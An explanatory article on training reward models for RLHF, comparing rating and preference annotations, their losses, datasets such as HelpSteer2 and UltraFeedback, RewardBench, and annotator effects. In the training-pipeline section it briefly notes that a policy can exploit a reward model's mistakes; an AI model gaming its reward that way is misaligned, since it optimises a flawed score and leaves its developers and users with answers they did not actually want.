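# Combining rating and preference annotations when training reward models

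## Reward models and the two ways of annotating answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. Since nobody can read every answer a model produces during training, developers first train another network, the *reward model*, to predict the judgements. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

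The judgements usually come in one of two formats. For a *rating*, an annotator scores one answer on a fixed scale, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. For a *preference*, an annotator judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers have typically trained a reward model on one format or the other, and for a long time no public dataset allowed a fair comparison. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, released preferences for answers whose ratings the company had already published. This let researchers compare the formats on the same answers and train one reward model on both.

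### The training pipeline

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF to control problems, in which software agents learned complex behaviour from human feedback. In 2019 researchers applied it to language models, asking people to choose among four completions of a text. Later work on summarisation asked people to compare two instead.

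*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reduces the procedure to three steps: collect judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model on the reward model's scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), illustrates each step.

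1. **Collecting judgements.** About 40 contractors read between four and nine answers to each prompt and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 preferences. The training set covered some 33,000 prompts.

2. **Fitting the reward model.** The researchers trained a network to predict which answer of each pair the contractors had ranked higher. It had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language model in the project (175 billion), because reward models of the larger size could be unstable in training.

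3. **Training the policy.** In reinforcement learning the model under training is called the *policy*. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers also subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted too far from its starting point. Without such a brake, a policy can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes, since the scores are only an approximation of what people think.

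InstructGPT had one stage before these, in which the language model learned to imitate answers written by the contractors. After the whole procedure, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest.

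### From language model to reward model

A reward model usually starts life as a language model. A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) at each position, and its last layer turns the vector into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, developers remove that last layer and put in its place a much smaller one that outputs a single number. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the operation as

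r(x, y) = h · w

where x is the prompt, y the answer, h the vector at the last position of the combined text, and w a list of weights of the same length as h. The last position is the natural place to read off a score because it is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole answer. Training then adjusts both w and the weights of the underlying language model, so the network can reuse what it already learned about language.

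The new layer can just as easily output several numbers. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with five outputs, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Other designs include generative reward models, which write their verdict as text, and models that read two answers together and report only which is better. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a commercial chatbot system, trained one model to score single answers and another to compare pairs. It used both for evaluation but only the single-answer scores for reinforcement learning. That division makes sense because reinforcement learning requires a score for each answer the policy produces, even when there isn't another answer to compare it with.

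### The two losses

Training a network means reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the data. Ratings and preferences need different losses.

For a rating s, the usual choice is the squared error:

(r − s)²

The loss is zero when the reward model's score r equals the rating, and it grows with the square of the difference between them. If the rating is 3, a score of 2.5 gives a loss of 0.25 and a score of 1 gives a loss of 4. When several annotators rate the same answer differently, the score with the lowest total loss is the average of their ratings. A reward model trained this way is called a *regression reward model*, and its scores predict ratings on the annotators' scale.

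A preference contains no target number, only an order. To get from an order to a loss, developers assume a relation between scores and choices that goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, a lead of 2 points 88%, and a lead of 3 points 95%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotator actually made:

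−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 point, and 1.31 when it trails by 1 point. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, not on how high they are. A wider lead for the chosen answer always lowers the loss, but by less and less, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong or scores closely. Disagreement among annotators also limits how large the lead should be. If three out of four prefer A, the best lead for A is about 1.1 points, which corresponds to a probability of 75%.

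Although the loss compares two answers during training, Xiao and Zhu point out that developers use the finished reward model to score each answer alone.

### Four answers to two prompts

An invented example shows what a reward model can and cannot learn from each loss. Prompt P has two good answers, A and B. Annotators rate both 3 out of 4 for helpfulness but slightly prefer A. Prompt Q has two bad answers, C and D. Annotators give C a 1 and D a 0, and slightly prefer C.

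The table shows three sets of scores that a reward model might assign, with the average of each loss for each set. Lower is better in both columns.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Squared error against the ratings | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3.2, 2.8, 1, 0 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 0.2, −0.2, 5, 4 | 12.52 | 0.41 |

The top row fits the ratings perfectly and gives A and B the same score. A real network will rarely give two different answers exactly the same score, so it would rank one above the other, but nothing in the ratings of A and B favours the right one, and the squared error pulls their scores together. This situation is realistic. Two answers can both earn a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give this as a reason for collecting preferences separately.

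The middle and bottom rows fit the preferences equally well, yet the bottom row gives the bad answers to Q much higher scores than the good answers to P. Subtracting 3 from both scores on P and adding 4 to both scores on Q turns the middle row into the bottom row and leaves the difference within each pair unchanged. Wang, Dong and colleagues state more generally that adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to a Bradley-Terry reward gives an equivalent reward. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that such a score should not be read as an absolute measure of quality.

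Developers sometimes re-centre the scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the answers the contractors wrote had an average score of zero. But this adds the same constant on every prompt, so it cannot correct the positions of P and Q relative to each other.

The middle row keeps P's answers well above Q's and A ahead of B, with only a tiny squared error. Neither kind of annotation alone is enough to identify it, which is the basic reason to use both.

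### Which datasets used which format

The best-known early datasets consist of preferences. They include InstructGPT's rankings and HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The workers could also indicate how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike.

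Researchers were also collecting ratings at this time, but they did not always train the reward model on them. InstructGPT's contractors gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 before ranking it, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), also collected both. More than 13,000 volunteers rated messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and humour, and ranked competing replies. The project trained its own reward models on the rankings, but its data is often described as a rating dataset because later researchers trained on the ratings.

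In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) introduced a dataset built around ratings. About 200 annotators scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on the five attributes that HelpSteer2 later kept, judging each answer independently of the others. The researchers argued that ratings scale better because their number grows linearly with the number of answers per prompt, while the number of possible comparisons grows with its square. Nine answers need nine ratings but allow 36 comparisons. However, a single ranking settles all 36 at once, as InstructGPT's contractors showed, which weakens the argument. *IRPM* (2026), a paper on generative reward models, also disagrees about cost, describing scores for single answers as more expensive to collect at scale than preferences.

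In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to score 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They then derived preference pairs from the scores and trained their reward model on them with a preference loss. These *converted preferences* differ from preferences that an annotator states, because they come from comparing two ratings afterwards. In the example above, conversion would recover the preference for C over D but would produce no preference between A and B.

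The two formats also overlapped during collection, because annotators who gave ratings could compare answers. GPT-4 scored four answers to a prompt together to keep its standards consistent. For HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each answer, and each of them rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other. NVIDIA's researchers found that this made the ratings better calibrated, which suggests that comparing answers helps people even when they are asked for absolute scores.

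Both formats remain in use. The reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* learn from preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) lists recent work that trains on numerical scores, along with several methods that convert such scores into pairs. The past results it surveys show no clear winner. Pairs did better than single scores in experiments on mathematical reasoning and on judging speech quality, but neither was consistently better in early experiments with Atari games.

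### How RewardBench works

Researchers in this literature usually compare reward models on RewardBench. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built it because annotators disagreed so often about the right choice in older test sets that accuracy on those sets topped out at 60 to 70%. They favoured pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug in one of two programs.

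Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random guessing wins 50% of items on average. There are 2,985 items in four categories: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). Within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally, although there are more than twice as many code items.

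Papers calculate the overall score differently. Lambert and colleagues included a fifth category, made up of the older test sets, at half the weight of the others. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 papers leave it out and take the plain average of the four main categories. The reward model ArmoRM scores 89.0 by the original formula and 90.8 by NVIDIA's. A plain average also gives small categories a lot of weight, so about 14 additional wins in Chat, or 18 in Chat Hard, can raise the overall score by one point.

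RewardBench favors preferences when it is used to compare them with ratings, because it only checks the order of two answers to the same prompt, which is exactly what a preference records. If A against B and C against D were test items, the bottom row of the table would get full marks despite ranking bad answers above good ones, while the top row would lose a point for the tie. Ratings also place answers to different prompts on one scale, but the score does not directly measure any benefit from this.

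The test has also become easy. NVIDIA's best HelpSteer2 model had reached 92.0 by June 2024, which left later models at most eight points to gain. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with new prompts written by people, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

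## What a dataset of ratings alone leaves out

A scale from 0 to 4 has only five values, so annotators often give the same rating to answers they could tell apart. Ratings also lose information because people differ in how they use a scale, and because the usual loss function assumes that the points on the scale are equally far apart. HelpSteer2 gives a rough measure of how much information is lost, because its annotators both rated the answers and compared them.

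### Coarse scales and crowded scores

A coarse scale does the most harm when ratings bunch together, because more answers tie. If annotators used all five values equally often, two answers picked at random would tie 20% of the time. If they gave 70% of answers a 4 and the rest a 3, two random answers would tie 58% of the time.

Better models could make this worse by pushing more answers towards the top of the scale. In the two HelpSteer datasets, this happened for coherence but not for helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues report that the average coherence rating rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, whose answers came from stronger models. The coherence ratings also varied less, and their correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. The average helpfulness rating rose only from 2.79 to 2.87, and the standard deviation of the helpfulness ratings grew from 0.98 to 1.27.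 The prompts and the annotation process also changed, so stronger models may not fully explain these differences.

Crowding is more severe when language models do the rating. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. On a scale from 1 to 10, some models gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. The researchers also checked how often the ratings agreed with GPT-4's preferences. These are the results for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters:

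| Scale | Preferred answer rated higher | Tie | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The finer scale reduced ties by 15 percentage points. About 11 of those points became correct orderings and 4 became wrong ones, so the extra values added information along with some noise. The ratings were also unstable. When asked for the same rating ten times, even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70 to 80% of the time.

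Language models can avoid the coarseness of whole-number ratings because they assign a probability to every possible score. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and gives another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 3.6 and 3.9. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the loss of this detail as a main reason a model's scores contradict its own comparisons. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), taking the most likely score produced more ties than any other method. Girrbach and colleagues raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points by using the averages instead. Human annotators don't report such probabilities, but averaging several people's ratings also produces values between the whole numbers.

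### Annotators who use the scale differently

One annotator may give a 3 where another would give a 4. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored the same creative proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, found similar differences in ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were relatively severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Most rarely used the low scores, and many often gave a 7 for accuracy and coherence. The researchers separated the quality of a summary from the habits of its rater with a *many-facet Rasch model*, a standard tool in educational testing:

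log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives score k instead of the score just below it. The odds rise with the quality of the summary and fall if the attribute is hard to score well on, the rater is severe, or the step up to k is large. After this correction, two models trained with human feedback overtook the model with the highest raw average.

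Language models differ in severity too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had several models score the same 977 exam essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human reference and the most severe scored 189 points below it. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed the difference in severity.

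The effect of an annotator's severity depends on which answers that annotator rates. If one person rates both answers to a prompt, a constant tendency to score low doesn't change the difference between the scores. The bias remains when comparing answers across prompts that different people rated, and comparison across prompts is supposed to be the main strength of ratings. HelpSteer2 reduces the problem by averaging several annotators' ratings of each answer. A Rasch correction would be difficult there because it needs raters who have scored some of the same material, and Wang, Dong and colleagues note that their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely shared samples.

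### Unequal steps and several attributes

Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 ("mostly helpful") to 4 ("perfectly helpful"). Nothing in the annotation guarantees this, and the second step could be a much larger or much smaller improvement than the first.

Unequal gaps between rating levels can distort comparisons of averages, even though a single 4 still beats a single 3. Suppose the ratings 2, 3 and 4 stand for true qualities of 2, 3 and 6. Six out of ten annotators give answer E a 2 and four give it a 4, while all ten give answer F a 3. F has the higher average rating, 3 against 2.8, but E has the higher average quality, 3.6 against 3. A regression reward model learns the average rating, so it would favour F. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that more data does not fix such reversals. Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing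 ordinal data with metric models* adds that there is no sure way to detect these errors while treating the ratings as ordinary numbers.

They recommend models that learn the spacing of the scale from the data. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe one version, which they apply to graded preferences:

P(rating ≤ k) = σ(c_k − s)

Here s is the answer's underlying score and c_k is a learned cut point between the ratings k and k + 1. The cut points can be any distance apart, so the steps between ratings no longer have to be equal. Another option is to predict how many annotators will choose each rating, and *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes losses for this. These losses would distinguish E, whose annotators disagreed, from an answer that everyone placed near 2.8.

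Sometimes the steps of a rating scale are not even in order. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds were out of order, so a higher category could have a lower threshold than the one before it. The models still agreed closely with each other on most questions, which shows that agreement between raters is not enough to validate a scale. Despite the disordered thresholds, scores fitted to the models' ratings alone ranked the comments much as scores fitted to human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.92.

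Rating several attributes creates a further problem, because reinforcement learning needs a single reward. To get one, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined three of HelpSteer2's five attributes:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose one answer is rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, another is rated 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness, and both are rated 4 for coherence. With the researchers' weights, the first scores higher, 6.95 to 6.80. With equal weights they tie, and on helpfulness alone the second scores higher. The ratings don't determine which of these results is right. The researchers chose the weights that best separated the chosen from the rejected answers on RewardBench prompts, so they needed preferences to decide how to combine their ratings. That also makes RewardBench a less independent test of the combined score.

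Such conflicts are probably uncommon in HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues later trained one reward model on helpfulness alone and another on all five attributes. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, 93.0 against 92.4.

### Ratings and preferences for the same pairs

The preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference come from the same annotation task as the ratings. Annotators first rated both answers, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could mark both answers as invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result, so a pair ended up with no overall preference when its annotators disagreed about which answer was better.

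Ratings and preferences mostly agree. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness ratings. The rating difference was 3 or 4 points for 93.4% of the strongest preferences and 1 point for 58.0% of the slight ones.

The mismatches are mainly among close pairs. The following table is calculated from the published percentages and gives shares of all pairs.

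| | Overall preference | No overall preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different helpfulness ratings | 66% | 7% | 73% |
| Equal helpfulness ratings | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Total | 78% | 22% | 100% |

Annotators preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, which is 12% of all pairs. Ratings alone miss these preferences. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the ratings differed by at least one point but there was no overall preference, which the researchers attribute to disagreements that averaged out.

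The 45.5% probably overstates how many real distinctions the ratings missed. Annotators had to choose one answer, and three annotators choosing at random between two indistinguishable answers would all agree a quarter of the time. The correlation of 0.90 may also be too high as a general estimate. People who have just rated two answers are likely to choose in line with their ratings, so a cleaner comparison would require collecting ratings and preferences independently.

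### How ratings become preferences

The simplest way to convert ratings into preferences is to prefer the answer with the higher rating and drop the pair if the ratings are equal. Wang, Dong and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings to train a language model directly on preferences, without a reward model. They kept 7,221 of roughly 10,150 training pairs and dropped the other 29% because the ratings were tied.

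UltraFeedback has more information about each answer, because GPT-4 gave each one four scores from 1 to 5. Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores and compared the averages. An average of four such scores can take 17 values, so ties are less likely than with a single score. Four answers to each of 63,967 prompts allow 383,802 pairs, and the final dataset has 340,025, or 89%. Most of the missing pairs were presumably ties. The researchers also used the difference between the averages as a margin in the loss, which preserves some information about how far apart the answers were.

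The developers of the chat model Zephyr made only one pair per prompt from the same data, using the answer with the highest average score and one of the other three, chosen at random. Cui and colleagues also tried replacing the four scores with a single overall score. A reward model trained on the overall scores agreed with human preferences 69.9% of the time on average across four test sets, compared with 71.0% for one trained on the averaged scores. But GPT-4 had given the overall scores to one answer at a time and the four separate scores to all the answers together, so the use of separate scores may not explain the difference.

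Averaging gives the four attributes equal weight, so an answer with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 beats one with four 4s, even if the 2 is for truthfulness. It also doesn't make the steps of the scale equal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) reviews a nearly century-old debate on this point and cites several critics who argue that averaging ordered categories cannot produce evenly spaced values.

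Converting ratings into preferences cannot recover a distinction that the annotators did not record. If two answers have equal ratings, swapping them leaves the ratings unchanged, so a rule that uses only the ratings cannot consistently favour either answer. Collecting ratings on more attributes or from more annotators can help, but only because it adds information before the conversion.

Converting ratings into preferences can also create preferences that annotators did not hold. In HelpSteer2, annotators had no overall preference in about one in ten pairs with different helpfulness ratings, yet simply preferring the higher-rated response would turn all of these pairs into training examples. In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got comparatively poor results from training Bradley-Terry models on converted preferences.

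### What ratings are good for

Ratings carry an absolute level, so an annotator can give two bad answers a 0 each. HelpSteer2-Preference needed an extra option for this case, "Neither response is valid", and excluded the judgements that used it.

The absolute level is also useful for filtering data. A developer can keep every answer with a predicted helpfulness of at least 3. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the developer can only keep the best answer to each prompt, which may still be poor. A regression reward model's scores also typically stay within the annotators' range, so a 3 still means "mostly helpful". By contrast, the scores of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on RewardBench answers.

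A fixed threshold is less reliable when annotators interpret the scale differently. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of annotation formats, lists comparison across prompts as an advantage of ratings but also describes them as more subjective and noisier than rankings. Clear instructions help annotators rate consistently. While HelpSteer2 was being collected, the vendor and the researchers clarified difficult cases and removed unreliable annotators, and agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

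Rating attributes separately also shows why an answer scored well or badly. A preference for a longer answer might reflect its accuracy or just its length, while ratings for correctness and verbosity distinguish the two. Developers can then change each attribute's weight without collecting new annotations. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's attributes in this way to represent users with different priorities and test how well a model can adapt to each.

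## What a dataset of preferences alone leaves out

A preference can separate two answers that share a rating, but it doesn't show how good either answer is, which matters when someone wants to interpret a score by itself. Most preference datasets also omit how much better the chosen answer is. That difference is important when a model has to get worse on some prompts to get better on others.

### Why the level of a score is arbitrary

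The example of prompts P and Q showed that shifting all the scores on a prompt leaves the preference loss unchanged. If c(x) is the shift for prompt x, the loss becomes

−log σ((r_chosen + c(x)) − (r_rejected + c(x))) = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The c(x) terms cancel, so more preferences don't help as long as each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt.

The cancellation also happens at each training step. If the model gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of winning, the loss pushes that answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, each with a strength of 0.3. The average of the two scores gets no direct push, though it can still move because all scores depend on the same weights. A network that learns to lower the score of answers with factual errors will probably do so on every prompt, so bad answers may tend to score below good answers to other prompts, but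 the loss does not enforce this.

The best reward model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues started as a regression model that predicted helpfulness from 0 to 4. Training on preferences moved its scores far outside that scale, to a range of −33.50 to 2.65, though the researchers also extrapolated the change in weights beyond the end of training, which may have stretched the range. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be rejected as chosen.

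The figure of −15 is weaker evidence than it looks, and the algebra is the stronger argument. A chosen answer on RewardBench only has to be better than the rejected answer to the same prompt, so the chosen answer to a hard prompt can be worse than the rejected answer to an easy one. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model could therefore have a score at which chosen and rejected answers are equally common.

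The arbitrary level causes practical trouble when developers combine several reward models. One cautious method scores an answer with each model and keeps the lowest score. If one model's scores on a prompt all sit 10 points below the others', the lowest score is always that model's, and the others have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) fixes this by adding a small penalty to the loss:

η (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

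The penalty pulls the average of the two scores towards zero on every prompt, so all the models' scores are centred around the same level. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds the same penalty to a reward model with several output layers, because the layers' scores could otherwise drift apart.

However, the penalty only imposes a convention. In the earlier example, the best-fitting scores were 3.2 and 2.8 for the good answers A and B, and 1 and 0 for the bad answers C and D. Centring each pair on zero gives 0.2 and −0.2 for A and B, and 0.5 and −0.5 for C and D, so C now scores higher than A.

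Comparisons between answers to different prompts would help more. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the method does not require the two answers to share a prompt. If annotators compared A with C, c(P) and c(Q) would no longer cancel, and enough of these comparisons would leave a single constant for the whole dataset. But annotators may find it hard to compare answers as different as a poem and a piece of tax advice.

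### What choice frequencies reveal about the size of a gap

The loss depends on the size of the gap between two scores, so preferences contain some information about that size, which comes from how often annotators agree. If a share p of them prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(p / (1 − p)). The table below also gives the gap under Thurstone's older model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function.

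| Share preferring A | Lead under Bradley-Terry | Lead under the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

According to Sun and colleagues, both conversions assume that every answer has a fixed true value and that each annotator misjudges it by an amount specific to that annotator. The difference between an annotator's errors on the two answers follows a logistic distribution in the Bradley-Terry model and a normal distribution in Thurstone's.

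The choice between a logistic and a normal curve for converting agreement rates into reward gaps changes the relative size of large gaps. Going from 75% to 99.9% agreement multiplies the gap by 6.3 with the logistic curve and by 4.6 with the normal curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) warns that assuming the wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy, and develops methods that don't assume a particular curve.

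A bigger practical problem is that p is usually unknown. With three annotators, the observed share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the best-fitting reward lead for the winner is either 0.69 or infinite, and with one annotator it is always infinite. HelpSteer2-Preference collected choices from three to five annotators for most pairs but merged them into one label before training.

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of competing language models. It had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N unrelated scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

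Reward models avoid this problem because they calculate each score from features of the text rather than estimating it separately, so what they learn from one pair applies to similar pairs. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one program with a bug and one without, and annotators prefer the working program in 80 of them. A network that recognises bugs but doesn't memorise individual pairs will fit these preferences best by scoring the working program about 1.4 higher. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, if the true reward varies smoothly with the text's features.

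A network that memorises its training pairs can keep widening the gap between the two scores in each pair, so the gaps in a finished reward model depend partly on when training stopped. This widening may partly explain why Wang, Bukharin and colleagues saw overfitting when they trained Bradley-Terry models for more than one pass over the data, although they trained their regression models for two.

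### What the loss recovers when its assumptions fail

The Bradley-Terry model also limits which combinations of choice frequencies are possible. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 in each comparison. Under the model, these odds multiply to 9 to 1, so 90% of annotators must prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no set of scores fits all three frequencies.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false, training finds the scores whose choice probabilities come closest to the real ones. They define closeness using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and give more weight to pairs that appear more often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice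 probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the assumption held and 6.6 when it didn't. More data reduced the error in both cases, but some error will always remain when the assumption is false.

They also identify a case in which the assumption does hold. Suppose a dataset's makers draw each winning answer from one source and each losing answer independently from another, such as a strong and a weak language model. The score that training recovers is then

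r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

where p₊ is the probability of the answer among winners and p₋ its probability among losers. An answer that is ten times as common among winners gets a score of 2.3. The score would be the same whether the strong model favours that answer because it is correct or because it has a particular style of formatting. If the makers instead produce each winner by editing the loser, the sources are no longer independent and the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

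Large gaps don't guarantee accurate rankings either. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback. Training on SHP, which contains answers from online forums, gave 78.4% accuracy, against 74.0% for HH-RLHF, even though the average gap was smaller with SHP (8.8 against 10.8). The researchers attribute SHP's higher accuracy to comparisons that better cover the differences in the test pairs.

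### Annotators who want different things

So far, we have assumed that each answer has one true value, which annotators perceive with some error. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) review what happens when people value answers differently. They show that in this case, choice frequencies don't reveal which answer has the higher average value, even if the frequencies are exact and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model.

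Suppose nine out of ten people value A 1 point above B, while the tenth values B 20 points above A. The nine choose A about 73% of the time and the tenth almost never does, so A wins 66% of comparisons. But on average, people value B 1.1 points above A. A would also win 66% of comparisons if everyone valued it 0.65 points above B. A reward model would learn the same lead for A in both cases.

With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers to a prompt by how often each is preferred to another answer drawn at random. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. When people disagree, an answer's rank can therefore depend on which other answers are in the dataset. Adding several near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others even if nobody's preferences change.

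*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how much value this can lose. It compares the best achievable average value with the average value of the answer a method selects, when all values lie between 0 and 1. The result depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. For large β, standard RLHF can fall short by a factor of at least about β, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a factor much below β/2. These are worst cases, so typical losses could be much smaller.

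More information from each annotator would reduce the ambiguity. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to work out the mix of tastes. Response times can also help, since people tend to decide faster when the options differ greatly in value. In tests where the true values were known, *ResponseRank* (2025) used response times to recover the size of these differences more accurately than a plain Bradley-Terry model did.

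### A theorem about choosing between models

The missing gap size can cause errors even without disagreement. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, call data *ordinal* if they contain only an order and *cardinal* if they also contain amounts. They prove that, even for a single developer whose judgements are always consistent, no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons of answers can always select the model that the developer would most prefer.

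The developer in the theorem has preferences over whole models, and these satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory. The developer can compare any two models, the comparisons are transitive, and small changes to a model don't cause sudden jumps in its value. Mixing two models with the same third model also never reverses the preference between them. Together, the axioms imply that the developer ranks models by a sum over prompts:

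Σ_x Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the answer's value to the developer. The value can include how important the prompt is.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the other. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their comparisons of answers are identical, so an algorithm given only those comparisons has to select the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

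Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far more valuable.

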